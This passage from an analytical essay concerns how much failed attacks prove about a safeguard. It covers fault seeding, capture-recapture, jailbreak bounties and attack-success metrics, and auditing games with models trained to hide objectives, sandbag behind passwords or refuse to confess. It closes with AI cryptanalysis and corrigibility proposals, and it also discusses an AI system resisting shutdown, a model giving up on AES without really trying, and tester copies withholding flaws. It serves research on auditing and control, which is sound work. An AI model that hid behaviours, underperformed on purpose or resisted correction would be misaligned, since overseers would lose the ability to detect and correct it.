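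If 0.3% of determined attackers succeed, about thirty out of ten thousand will, and any of them can share the method with the rest. In May, Anthropic (2025) moved to an invite-only bounty for the same kind of safeguard on its newer model, Claude Opus 4. An invited group can't be as varied as the public, but the company also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums, so it has some chance of learning about those the invited group misses.

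## How to tell whether the attackers would have found a flaw

When the 183 people Anthropic invited to attack its safeguard found no universal jailbreak, nobody knew how likely they would have been to find one if it existed. The public trial later gave a rough idea, but most proposals never get a second group of attackers. How much surviving an attack should raise confidence depends mainly on this detection probability, yet people usually guess it. They could instead measure it by hiding known flaws and counting how many the attackers find, or by comparing what separate attackers find in the same system.

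### Planting errors in a program

In the early 1970s the software engineer Harlan Mills suggested adding known errors to a program before giving it to testers. If the testers find 73 of 100 planted errors, they have probably found about 73% of the real ones too. In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a set of teaching notes, they also find 219 real errors. With S planted errors, of which the testers find s, and r real errors found, the estimated number of real errors is

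N = r × S ÷ s = 219 × 100 ÷ 73 = 300

About 81 real errors remain, along with 27 planted ones that somebody now has to remove.

If nobody has found a flaw in a proposal, r is zero, so the formula estimates zero flaws however bad the testers were. In that case, s ÷ S is more useful because it estimates the probability that the testers would detect a flaw. If they find 73% of planted flaws and no real one, the Bayes factor is 3.7, which raises a 20% chance of soundness to 48%. This estimate of detection probability is rough if there are only a few planted flaws. Testers who find all five of five might have a true detection probability of only 55%, since at that rate they would still find all five about one time in twenty.

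Measuring sensitivity this way sometimes shows that a search was worthless. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that looks for signs that a language model has already seen a public test by comparing its answers on the public questions with its answers on other versions of them. The researchers planted an advantage of known size in their data to test whether the audit would detect it. With 100 questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points, and it detected one of twenty points only 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small is therefore no evidence that the model's advantage is below ten points.

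### Auditing games

AI researchers now plant flaws in models to run auditing games. One group trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit mistakes in how it was scored and to hide that it did so. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

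Three of the four teams succeeded, which suggests a detection probability of 75% and a Bayes factor of 4 for one team's failure. But with only four teams, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the Bayes factor anywhere from 1.2 to more than 100. All four teams also searched for the same objective, and they might have done much worse with a different one.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator and many more targets. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version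 and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

| Investigator's tools and targets | Success rate | Bayes factor if a search with this detection probability finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 1.6 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.4 |
| Best tool, on the type of model where it worked best | 86.6% | 7.5 |
| Average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 1.3 |

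The best tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to continue. It worked very well on models trained on documents. But on the hardest type of model, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. So the value of a failed search as evidence depends heavily on how the model learned the behaviour, which auditors of a real system may not know.

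The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. In 60 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, the investigator noticed that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals. It noticed a model's deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of automated test conversations, it found the second behaviour in 41 runs but the first in only 37, because it had started relying on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions of its own. A single detection probability for "hidden behaviours" would therefore be misleading even for one investigator.

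Success rates also don't measure false alarms. The investigator makes ten guesses about every model, so it would make ten about a harmless one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested a different AI auditor, which could answer that a model had nothing to hide. On a model with no planted behaviour, the auditor gave that answer in only 8% of trials when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals. It usually invented a goal of maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, it cleared the same model about half the time. By Kaur's formula, an auditor's failure to raise an alarm is strong evidence only if alarms are much more common for bad models than for good ones.

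*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors on harmless models as well. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave a small team five models. Two had been trained to hide their abilities on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. To confuse the auditors, some of the models were given odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two bad models and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught the one they had missed but still got only two of five right, the same score they would have got by accusing every model without testing any.

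Training both bad models on a single correct answer from the test did restore their full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

John Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) recount in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Many planted behaviours in AI models are probably also much easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, in a way that researchers can often read. A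 behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave traces that are more spread out.

People can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and auditors tend to think of the same ones. Players in an auditing game who know there is a flaw to find may keep looking long after a real auditor would have stopped.

Testing attackers on planted flaws can greatly overstate how much a failed attack should raise confidence. If attackers find 75% of planted flaws but only 37.5% of natural ones, the Bayes factor of a failed attack is 1.6 rather than 4.

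Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the auditors' opponents trained models specifically to get past them, whereas a model that came to hide an ability on its own might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. The only way to learn which effect is larger is to also test the same attackers on natural flaws.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) did this for software, using 40 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities at one organisation. The organisation's engineers, hired testers and bug bounty hunters had found these vulnerabilities. Such controls are more realistic than planted errors, but they leave out every flaw that all three groups missed. Attackers who find 90% of known natural flaws may therefore find a much smaller share of the unknown ones.

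### Comparing what two searchers find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws. Suppose one searcher finds n1 flaws and another finds n2, with m found by both. If they work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second searcher should find the same share of the first one's flaws as of all N flaws:

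m ÷ n1 = n2 ÷ N, so N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, gives an example in which two people debug a program that has 100 errors. They find 20 and 25 errors, including 6 in common, so the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 6, or about 83. Together they have found 39 different errors, which leaves an estimated 44 unfound. An overlap of 5 would have given an estimate of exactly 100, and an overlap of 4 would have given 125, so the estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small.

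We can also estimate a detection probability from the overlap, without planting any flaws. The second person found 6 of the 20 errors the first person found, or 30%.

If both searchers have the same blind spot, the estimate will be too low. Suppose neither can find 40 of the 100 flaws, and each finds 30 of the other 60, with 15 in common. The estimate is then 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60. If they continue until each has found all 60, the estimate is still 60, which implies that no flaws remain.

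Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If both searchers have the same chance of finding any particular flaw, but that chance varies between flaws, the estimate comes out at about

N ÷ (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the chances divided by their average. With 50 easy flaws that each searcher finds 80% of the time and 50 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time, v is 0.6 and the estimate is 74 instead of 100. The error goes the other way if the searchers specialise, because they then have fewer finds in common than independent searchers would.

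AI searchers are likely to find too many of the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *PROBE* (2026) reported that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones human maintainers fix. Two such agents might find mostly the same bugs and still miss much of what a maintainer would notice.

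Capture-recapture can estimate how often attackers find flaws if it is applied to their earlier work. It can't be applied to the unbroken proposal itself, because with no flaws found the formula becomes 0 × 0 ÷ 0. Suppose two groups have each reviewed the same 30 older proposals. The first group broke 12 and the second broke 10, including 6 that the first also broke. We can then estimate that 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 of the proposals were flawed. The first group broke 6 of the second group's 10, so its detection probability is about 60%. The second broke 6 of the first group's 12, so its detection probability is about 50%. Together they broke 16 proposals, which leaves 14 unbroken, of which about 4 are flawed and 10 are sound. If both groups fail to break a similar new proposal, it has about a 71% chance (10 ÷ 14) of being sound, or less if the groups tend to miss the same flaws.

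That calculation gives both a base rate and a detection probability from public records. It requires only that two groups review the same proposals without reading each other's comments, but critics on a forum rarely work that way.

### How well the estimates have done

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and had been inspected by six to eight software professionals at NASA, working separately. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared each team's estimates with the known number of defects.

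The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful, and even the best method for three was typically 27% too low. Some methods were closer on average but occasionally gave estimates several times too high. With four or more inspectors, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did reasonably well. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which adds more to the total when many defects have been found by only one inspector.

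Even the known totals included only defects that somebody had noticed, so the real shortfall may have been larger.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates tend to be too low and proposed correcting them using experience from earlier inspections. But in *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used natural defects in documents from a university course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded that most studies had evaluated the method and that the field needed experience in applying it.

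A method that tends to undercount the remaining flaws will make people too confident in a safety proposal, so its estimate is a better reason to keep searching than to stop.

### Attacks that leave no record

People rarely publish attacks that fail. Cryptographers can publish attacks on shortened ciphers, but a critic who spends three weeks on an alignment proposal and finds nothing usually has nothing to post. Suppose ten groups each spend a month on a proposal, and each has a 20% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. All ten fail, but only one reports it. If the groups are independent, their failures together have a Bayes factor of 9.3, which raises a 20% chance of soundness to 70%. A reader who knows about only one group can raise it only to 24%.

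The lost records would have been evidence in the proposal's favor. Without them, later critics also repeat the same work, or wrongly assume that someone has already tried the obvious attacks.

A useful record of a failed attack would include:

- the exact version of the proposal and the claim the attackers tried to refute;
- who the attackers were, how many hours and how much money they spent, and whether they were free to publish a break;
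- each approach they tried, how far it got, and why they stopped;
- how many planted or known flaws the same people found with the same methods.

In a record of failed attacks, the reason for abandoning each approach is particularly valuable. Nobody needs to retry an approach that has been proved not to work, but one dropped after two days for lack of time is a good place to start. Martindale and Panny's list of failed approaches to attacking SIKE is a rare example of such a record.

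AI searches should be easier to document, because software can log every run. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) recommends that developers who report flaws found with AI also report the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones and the total spending. Ten confirmed flaws could come from a dozen runs or a million, and if it took only a dozen, the next run that finds nothing is much stronger evidence of safety.

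According to Kaur, companies that test their own AI models routinely build some known to have a dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests reveal it. In nine public documents about advanced models, she found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Even a precise-looking figure can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses per prompt and didn't say how many of those 1,640 responses were harmful.

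### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an AI model to comply. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), we can conclude that a model with a rate of 5% is safer than one with a rate of 20% only if both figures accurately measure the same thing. AI researchers have made comparisons that are flawed in much the same way as comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one.

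In one case, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They gave their method 392 attempts at each request, sampling eight responses under each of 49 settings, but judged the rival on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so most of the difference could have come from the extra attempts.

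Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that makes its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 more sophisticated attacks on the same model, although it used a different judge to decide what counted as a success.

For the same reason, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests on the first try may or may not be hard to attack. If every request has a 1% chance of working each time it is sent, an attacker who keeps retrying will get nearly everything. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, retrying gains nothing. The first-try refusal rate is the same in both cases, so testers have to report the results for each request.

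Judges' mistakes can also make equally safe models look different. If an attack really succeeds at a rate a, and the judge recognises a share t of the successes and mistakes a share f of the failures for successes, then

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks on the first model as successes, and also 30% of the failed ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

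Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found one test set that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Complying with its ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one case. They recommend defining success before the test, checking that every request fits the definition, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and type of attack.

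### Flaws that nobody can plant

Researchers can't build a positive control for some of the flaws people fear most. A future AI system might undermine its supervisors in a way nobody has imagined, and researchers can't train a test model to do something they can't describe. If two searchers both miss every flaw of this kind, their findings have no overlap to compare. Counting the hours they spent doesn't help much either, because nobody has measured how long it takes to find one.

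A partial substitute is to test attackers on flaws that are new to them but that someone else has thought of. Organisers could ask people from several other fields to invent hidden behaviours, without telling the attackers what kinds to expect. If the attackers find 80% of the behaviours that resemble published examples and 20% of the outsiders' inventions, then 20% is the better estimate of the share they would find of flaws nobody has imagined. That estimate is probably still too high, because the outsiders were able to think of the behaviours they invented.

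Without even that, it seems safest to assume that the attackers would have missed such a flaw. Suppose a proposal has a 20% chance of being sound, a 40% chance of having a familiar kind of flaw and a 40% chance of having only an unfamiliar kind. Suppose also that the attackers would certainly have found any familiar flaw but missed any unfamiliar one. If they report no flaws, the chance that the proposal is sound rises to 33%, but the chance that it has an unfamiliar flaw rises to 67%.

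## Whether survival against past attackers carries over to stronger ones

If attackers could not have found a certain kind of flaw, their failure is no evidence that a proposal lacks it. Another attacker may still find it, and in 2026 that attacker has often been an AI system. Anyone who relies on a proposal therefore needs to know how far its survival against past attackers is evidence that it will survive stronger ones.

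### Flaws within reach and out of reach

Suppose 20 of 100 ciphers are sound, 50 have a flaw that cryptographers can find with today's techniques, and 30 have only flaws that they can't. Cryptographers study all 100 thoroughly and break the 50 with flaws they can find. Of the 50 that survive, 20 are sound, so survival has raised the chance that a cipher is sound from 20% to 40%.

Suppose a stronger attacker can find every flaw the cryptographers could, and half of the flaws they could not. It would have broken 65 of the original 100 ciphers, but it breaks only 15 of the 50 survivors, or 30%. Surviving the cryptographers is therefore some evidence that a cipher will survive the stronger attacker, because the cryptographers have already eliminated many of the ciphers that attacker would have broken.

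But the past attacks all miss the 30 out-of-reach flaws, so another century of the same attacks would still leave 20 sound ciphers and 30 flawed ones. A survivor's chances against the stronger attacker also depend on how many of the 30 flaws that attacker can reach, which we can't learn from a list of failed attacks.

An attacker who is only faster threatens a well-studied cipher less, since most of their work will repeat what others have done. Speed matters more if the earlier search was incomplete. If the cryptographers had found only 40 of the 50 ordinary flaws, a faster attacker would soon find the other ten. Even after someone breaks a cipher, it can be hard to tell whether the break took a new idea or just more work.

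### Sixty hours on HAWK

The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition before Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Its security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. The descriptions of two lattices can look completely different even when one lattice is a rotated copy of the other, and an attacker has to find the rotation.

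Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a way of mapping the lattice onto itself, would make this easier. They had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and Claude Mythos Preview found one. According to Anthropic, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management.

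Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. Two looked into the idea behind the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. If the first copy had been working alone, its log would have recorded a failed attack on HAWK and an incorrect reason for stopping.

The attack reduces the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant for testing, from 2^64 to 2^38. This reduction, a factor of about 67 million, makes the attack practical. For HAWK-512, the firmer limit is 108 bits, and Aumasson gives 81 bits as a speculative lower figure. HAWK's designers could restore the security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

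This is much less damage than SIKE suffered, but it would probably still count as a failure by the standard Bernstein applied to NIST's earlier candidates, since HAWK-512 now seems easier to break than AES. About a quarter of the candidates that survived the first round of that earlier competition failed within the next four years, nearly all before AI could help, so a failure like HAWK's was fairly likely even without AI. The attack also builds on results that human researchers had published, and one of them might have found it a year later. HAWK is good evidence that AI makes finding attacks faster and cheaper, but weaker evidence that AI can find flaws that people can't.

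### Shortened ciphers

Mythos Preview's attack on seven-round AES improves a method called meet-in-the-middle, in which the attacker works through part of the cipher in advance, stores the results in an enormous table and then looks for matches. This saves time but uses more memory. At one stage of the best earlier attack, the attacker had to look up each of 256 possible values. The model devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one.

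That would lower the 2013 figure of 2^99 steps to roughly 2^90, a modest gain after thirteen years. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it is infeasible in practice.

Anthropic then tried other schemes:

| Scheme | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | about 2^99 steps | 200 to 800 times faster |
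| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages, 2^86 steps | under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | more than 2^70 pairs, 2^90 decryptions | practical |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | not stated | not stated | less than 10 times better |

LEA is a cipher for small devices, and far fewer people have studied it than AES. The model's gain against LEA was far larger than its gain against AES, which fits the idea that surviving attacks is weaker evidence of a cipher's security when fewer people have tried to break it. But the announcement lists only the schemes where the model made progress, so we can't calculate a success rate. Both full ciphers are still unbroken.

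The company and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of full and shortened ciphers, to measure how well models can attack them. The shortened ones can serve as positive controls because cryptographers know that many of them are breakable. But a model's training data may include the published attack, and reproducing that attack isn't evidence that the model could have devised it.

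### When a good reputation discourages attack

At first the model wouldn't attack AES properly because it assumed the published attacks couldn't be improved. At the end of one early run, it explained that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. That run was weak evidence that AES could withstand the model, which had hardly tried to break it.

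The researcher responded that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds, and the researcher asked for seven. Over the next days, Claude kept returning to simple attacks and at one point proposed switching to another cipher. Each time, the researcher told it to keep looking for something worth publishing. Claude found the Möbius Bridge a few days later.

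A good reputation can therefore make later survival weaker evidence. Suppose a serious attempt to break a flawed cipher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, so one failed attempt gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of the cipher being sound. If the cipher's reputation leads nine attackers in ten to give up at once, the chance that a given attacker finds the flaw falls to 5%, and the factor falls to 1.05. Ten independent failures would give a combined factor of about 1,000 if every attacker worked seriously, but only 1.7 if each had a 90% chance of giving up.

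Copies of one model may do even worse, because they all learned the same reputation from the same texts. If there is a 90% chance that they all give up and a 10% chance that they all try, the factor can't exceed 1.11, however many copies the researcher runs.

For human cryptographers, a scheme's fame also encourages attacks. Breaking AES would make someone's career, so it is worth trying even with poor odds, and people did keep publishing attacks on it. The model had learned that the odds were poor and, without a career to gain, did not try until the researcher insisted. An obscure scheme with a reassuring security proof, as OCB2 was, discourages human attackers in the same way and offers them much less fame for breaking it.

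### The December 2026 disclosures

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Eight large companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

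Officials' public statements differed on how alarming this was. The NSA described "a significant threat" in its notice, but in a joint statement with two other agencies it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) mentions that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

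On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so they were there for decades before either company found them. According to the statement, they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact timeline.

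Specialists had already tried to work out details of the new attack from the NSA's wording. The agency's technical advisory asks organisations to record where they use certain algorithms. Its examples include elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but not RSA, an older public-key scheme. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2^128 steps. He also inferred that the new attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no progress in building quantum computers.

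In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) read the same list with less confidence. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would expect to see them in the advisory whether or not there was a new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) pointed out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, and that leaving an algorithm out doesn't mean it is insecure.

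Hurst's point is about the Bayes factor of the NSA's wording. If the NSA would have used this wording 90% of the time when the smaller curves had a weakness and 60% of the time when they didn't, the factor is 1.5. That would raise a 50% suspicion of a weakness to 60%, which is a good reason to prepare but not enough to call the smaller curves "likely broken".

Better evidence came a few days later from 钛媒体's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*, a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report of 7 December. It cites people familiar with the matter, who said that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, and that Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. That supports Valsorda on the kind of cryptography, though not necessarily on which curves. How much security the curves have lost and what an attack would cost are still not public. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is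 probably cooked* (2026) answers "*No idea*" to the question of how bad the damage is.

If the report is right, this is a much more serious case than HAWK, because few proposals of any kind have a better record of surviving attacks than elliptic-curve cryptography. It became public in the mid-1980s, and researchers had attacked it since then without finding a weakness like this in well-chosen curves. The reward for breaking it was also enormous, because Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves and anyone who could easily forge them could have taken other people's money.

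It also matters whether the two companies made the discovery independently. If their models found the same weakness without any hint, models of that strength can probably find it fairly reliably, and other developers' models soon will too. If OpenAI's researchers knew roughly where to look, their success is much weaker evidence that the weakness is easy to find. The joint statement uses the phrase "separately found", while the newspaper's sources described a reproduction, and both could be true.

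On this account, someone had an attack on elliptic curves for about two months without publishing it, so the absence of a published attack during that time was worthless as evidence. Withholding it was probably responsible, and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for much longer, but it makes future silence harder to interpret. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Both companies are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop such attacks. If nobody publishes a break of some other scheme next year, the strongest attackers may not have tried, or may have found one and told only the government.

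### Too few people or too much structure

The cryptographers Matthew Green and JP Aumasson both expect ciphers like AES to hold against stronger attackers. In a passage that Aumasson quotes, Green compares designing such a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. The steps are easy to perform but very hard to undo, and more intelligence probably won't make undoing them easier.

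There is less agreement about why public-key schemes should be weaker. One explanation is that too few people have studied them. Mathematicians know only a handful of problems that suit such a scheme, and perhaps nobody has examined even the old ones enough to rule out a good attack. Aumasson's explanation is that public-key schemes need mathematical structure that a good cipher lacks.

If the number of people who have studied a cipher is what matters, a little-studied cipher should be in danger, but if structure is what matters, it should be fairly safe. The LEA result partly supports the first prediction. LEA consists of additions, rotations and XORs, like BLAKE3, and the model greatly improved the attack on about half of its rounds. By contrast, the model gained less than a factor of ten on Poseidon, a hash function that Aumasson lists as an exception because it has algebraic structure.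 However, eleven rounds of LEA remain beyond the new attack, as the security margin is meant to ensure.

Lattices provide a better test because the same community studies them both with and without extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, which outside cryptographers reviewed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack exploits the extra structure, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices. Against the smallest versions of NIST's standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so earlier methods remain much better in practice. But it shows that if someone scaled these schemes up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

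So Aumasson seems right that structure predicts where attackers will make progress. The elliptic-curve report, if correct, also fits his explanation better than the one based on how many people have studied a scheme, because many people had studied those curves. It fits less well with his July forecast that language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes", which covers more than ciphers and hash functions. Elliptic curves are well established, though it is unclear whether the weakness amounts to a break.

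His other reasons for trusting ciphers vary in strength. He argues that most attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored thoroughly, so models are unlikely to invent a new class of attack. The Möbius Bridge is consistent with this, since it refined an old method. He also argues that the work is harder for a model because much of it consists of running experiments and interpreting odd statistics. This was already doubtful when he wrote, because Mythos Preview had run its own experiments for days at a time. Finally, he cites thousands of hours of mostly unpublished failures by human experts. These failures are good evidence that ciphers resist human experts, but counting them fully as evidence that ciphers resist AI would assume that survival against past attackers carries over to stronger ones.

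He also reported that when he asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from the 2026 EUROCRYPT conference, they found problems in most of them. This should worry designers who rely on proofs. A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, as with Arrow's theorem, but people had presumably read those papers carefully without catching the problems.

### What surviving an AI attack adds

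In the first example, 20 sound ciphers and 30 flawed ones had survived everything human cryptographers could do. If the stronger attacker then fails to break one of these ciphers, the cipher's chance of being sound rises from 40% to 57%. Suppose two further generations of models can each find half of the remaining flaws. A cipher that survives thorough attacks by all three generations then has an 84% chance of being sound.

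This is probably too optimistic, because there may be flaws that no generation of attackers can find. The record also becomes outdated quickly. According to Anthropic, models went within a year from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. Surviving attacks by Mythos Preview is therefore limited evidence that a proposal would survive the unreleased models that found the December weaknesses. To be useful, a record has to include the attacking model, the date and the amount of effort.

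CIRG treats Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" for their security. That seems reasonable because the same effort produced a result on a related problem, which serves as a kind of positive control. The group also asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, "our model found no attack" could describe a month of serious work or a run that ended after an hour because the cipher was well known.

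AI attackers have one great advantage over people as a source of evidence, because a laboratory can run a model on schemes whose flaws came to light only after its training data ended and count how often it finds them. A cryptographer who already knows how SIKE was broken can't be tested on it this way. HAWK can now be used to test any model trained before July 2026. If a model finds the flaw in 12 of 20 such schemes, its measured detection probability is about 60% for flaws that people could later describe.

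### When the system is more capable than its testers

For a rule meant to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown, the most dangerous attacker may be the system itself. If it is more capable than the people and models that tested the rule, it will be able to find some flaws that they could not.

If the figures for alignment proposals are the same as in the example of the 100 ciphers, 40% of those that survive thorough testing are sound. The other 60% have flaws that the testers can't find, so more testing by the same testers can't lower that figure. If the system can exploit every flaw, that 60% will fail, compared with 80% if there had been no testing.

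A developer could limit the claim to systems no more capable than the testers, which makes the record of failed attacks relevant again but leaves out the systems people worry about most. It could also test the proposal with increasingly capable attackers and see whether their success rate rises. A rise would be a clear warning, but a flat rate would give only limited reassurance, because attacks on elliptic curves had also made little progress for a long time.

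The developer could instead use testers as capable as the system, perhaps copies of it. These testers might then be able to find any attack the system could, but they must try and must report what they find. Claude's first attempts on AES show how easily a capable attacker can find nothing because it doesn't try, even when nobody suspects it has a motive to hold back. A copy of the system under test might have such a motive. Planted flaws would catch a tester that never tries, but not one that recognises and reports the planted flaws while withholding the real ones.

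Cryptographers can hedge against attacks they can't foresee by using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages hybrids. According to Valsorda, the NSA now explicitly allows one, against all its earlier recommendations, because it is the most widely available option. If two safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing against a stronger attacker, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 9%.

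It is as hard to establish that safeguards are independent as it was for attackers. OpenAI recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve certain logic problems, and researchers have already used the result to attack structured lattices slightly faster. Many security arguments can depend on a single conjecture like this. Similarly, two safeguards that both assume an AI system can't distinguish a test from real use would both fail if it can.

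Hybrids also help only if people can replace the part that fails. When the December warning came, post-quantum standards had existed since 2024, so Anthropic and OpenAI could plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Unlike a cipher, an AI system might resist replacement if it has found a flaw in the rule meant to make it accept correction.

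## What happened to alignment proposals under criticism

Long before any AI system could resist shutdown, researchers began looking for a rule that would make one accept it. They published proposals with fairly exact claims and attacked each other's, so we can see how long such a proposal survives serious criticism. The four proposals below are a small, hand-picked sample. All are well known and drew criticism that is easy to date, so the sample leaves out every proposal that nobody answered.

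### Utility indifference

Suppose an AI has explosives wired to it and a guard holds the detonator. If the AI decides to misbehave, it will probably start by taking control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed changing the AI's utility function, the score it tries to maximise, so that it would value being blown up exactly as much as succeeding and would have no reason to take control of either.

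Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied this idea to a shutdown button. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the others worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They wanted an agent that:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent this;
3. has no incentive to cause it;
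4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

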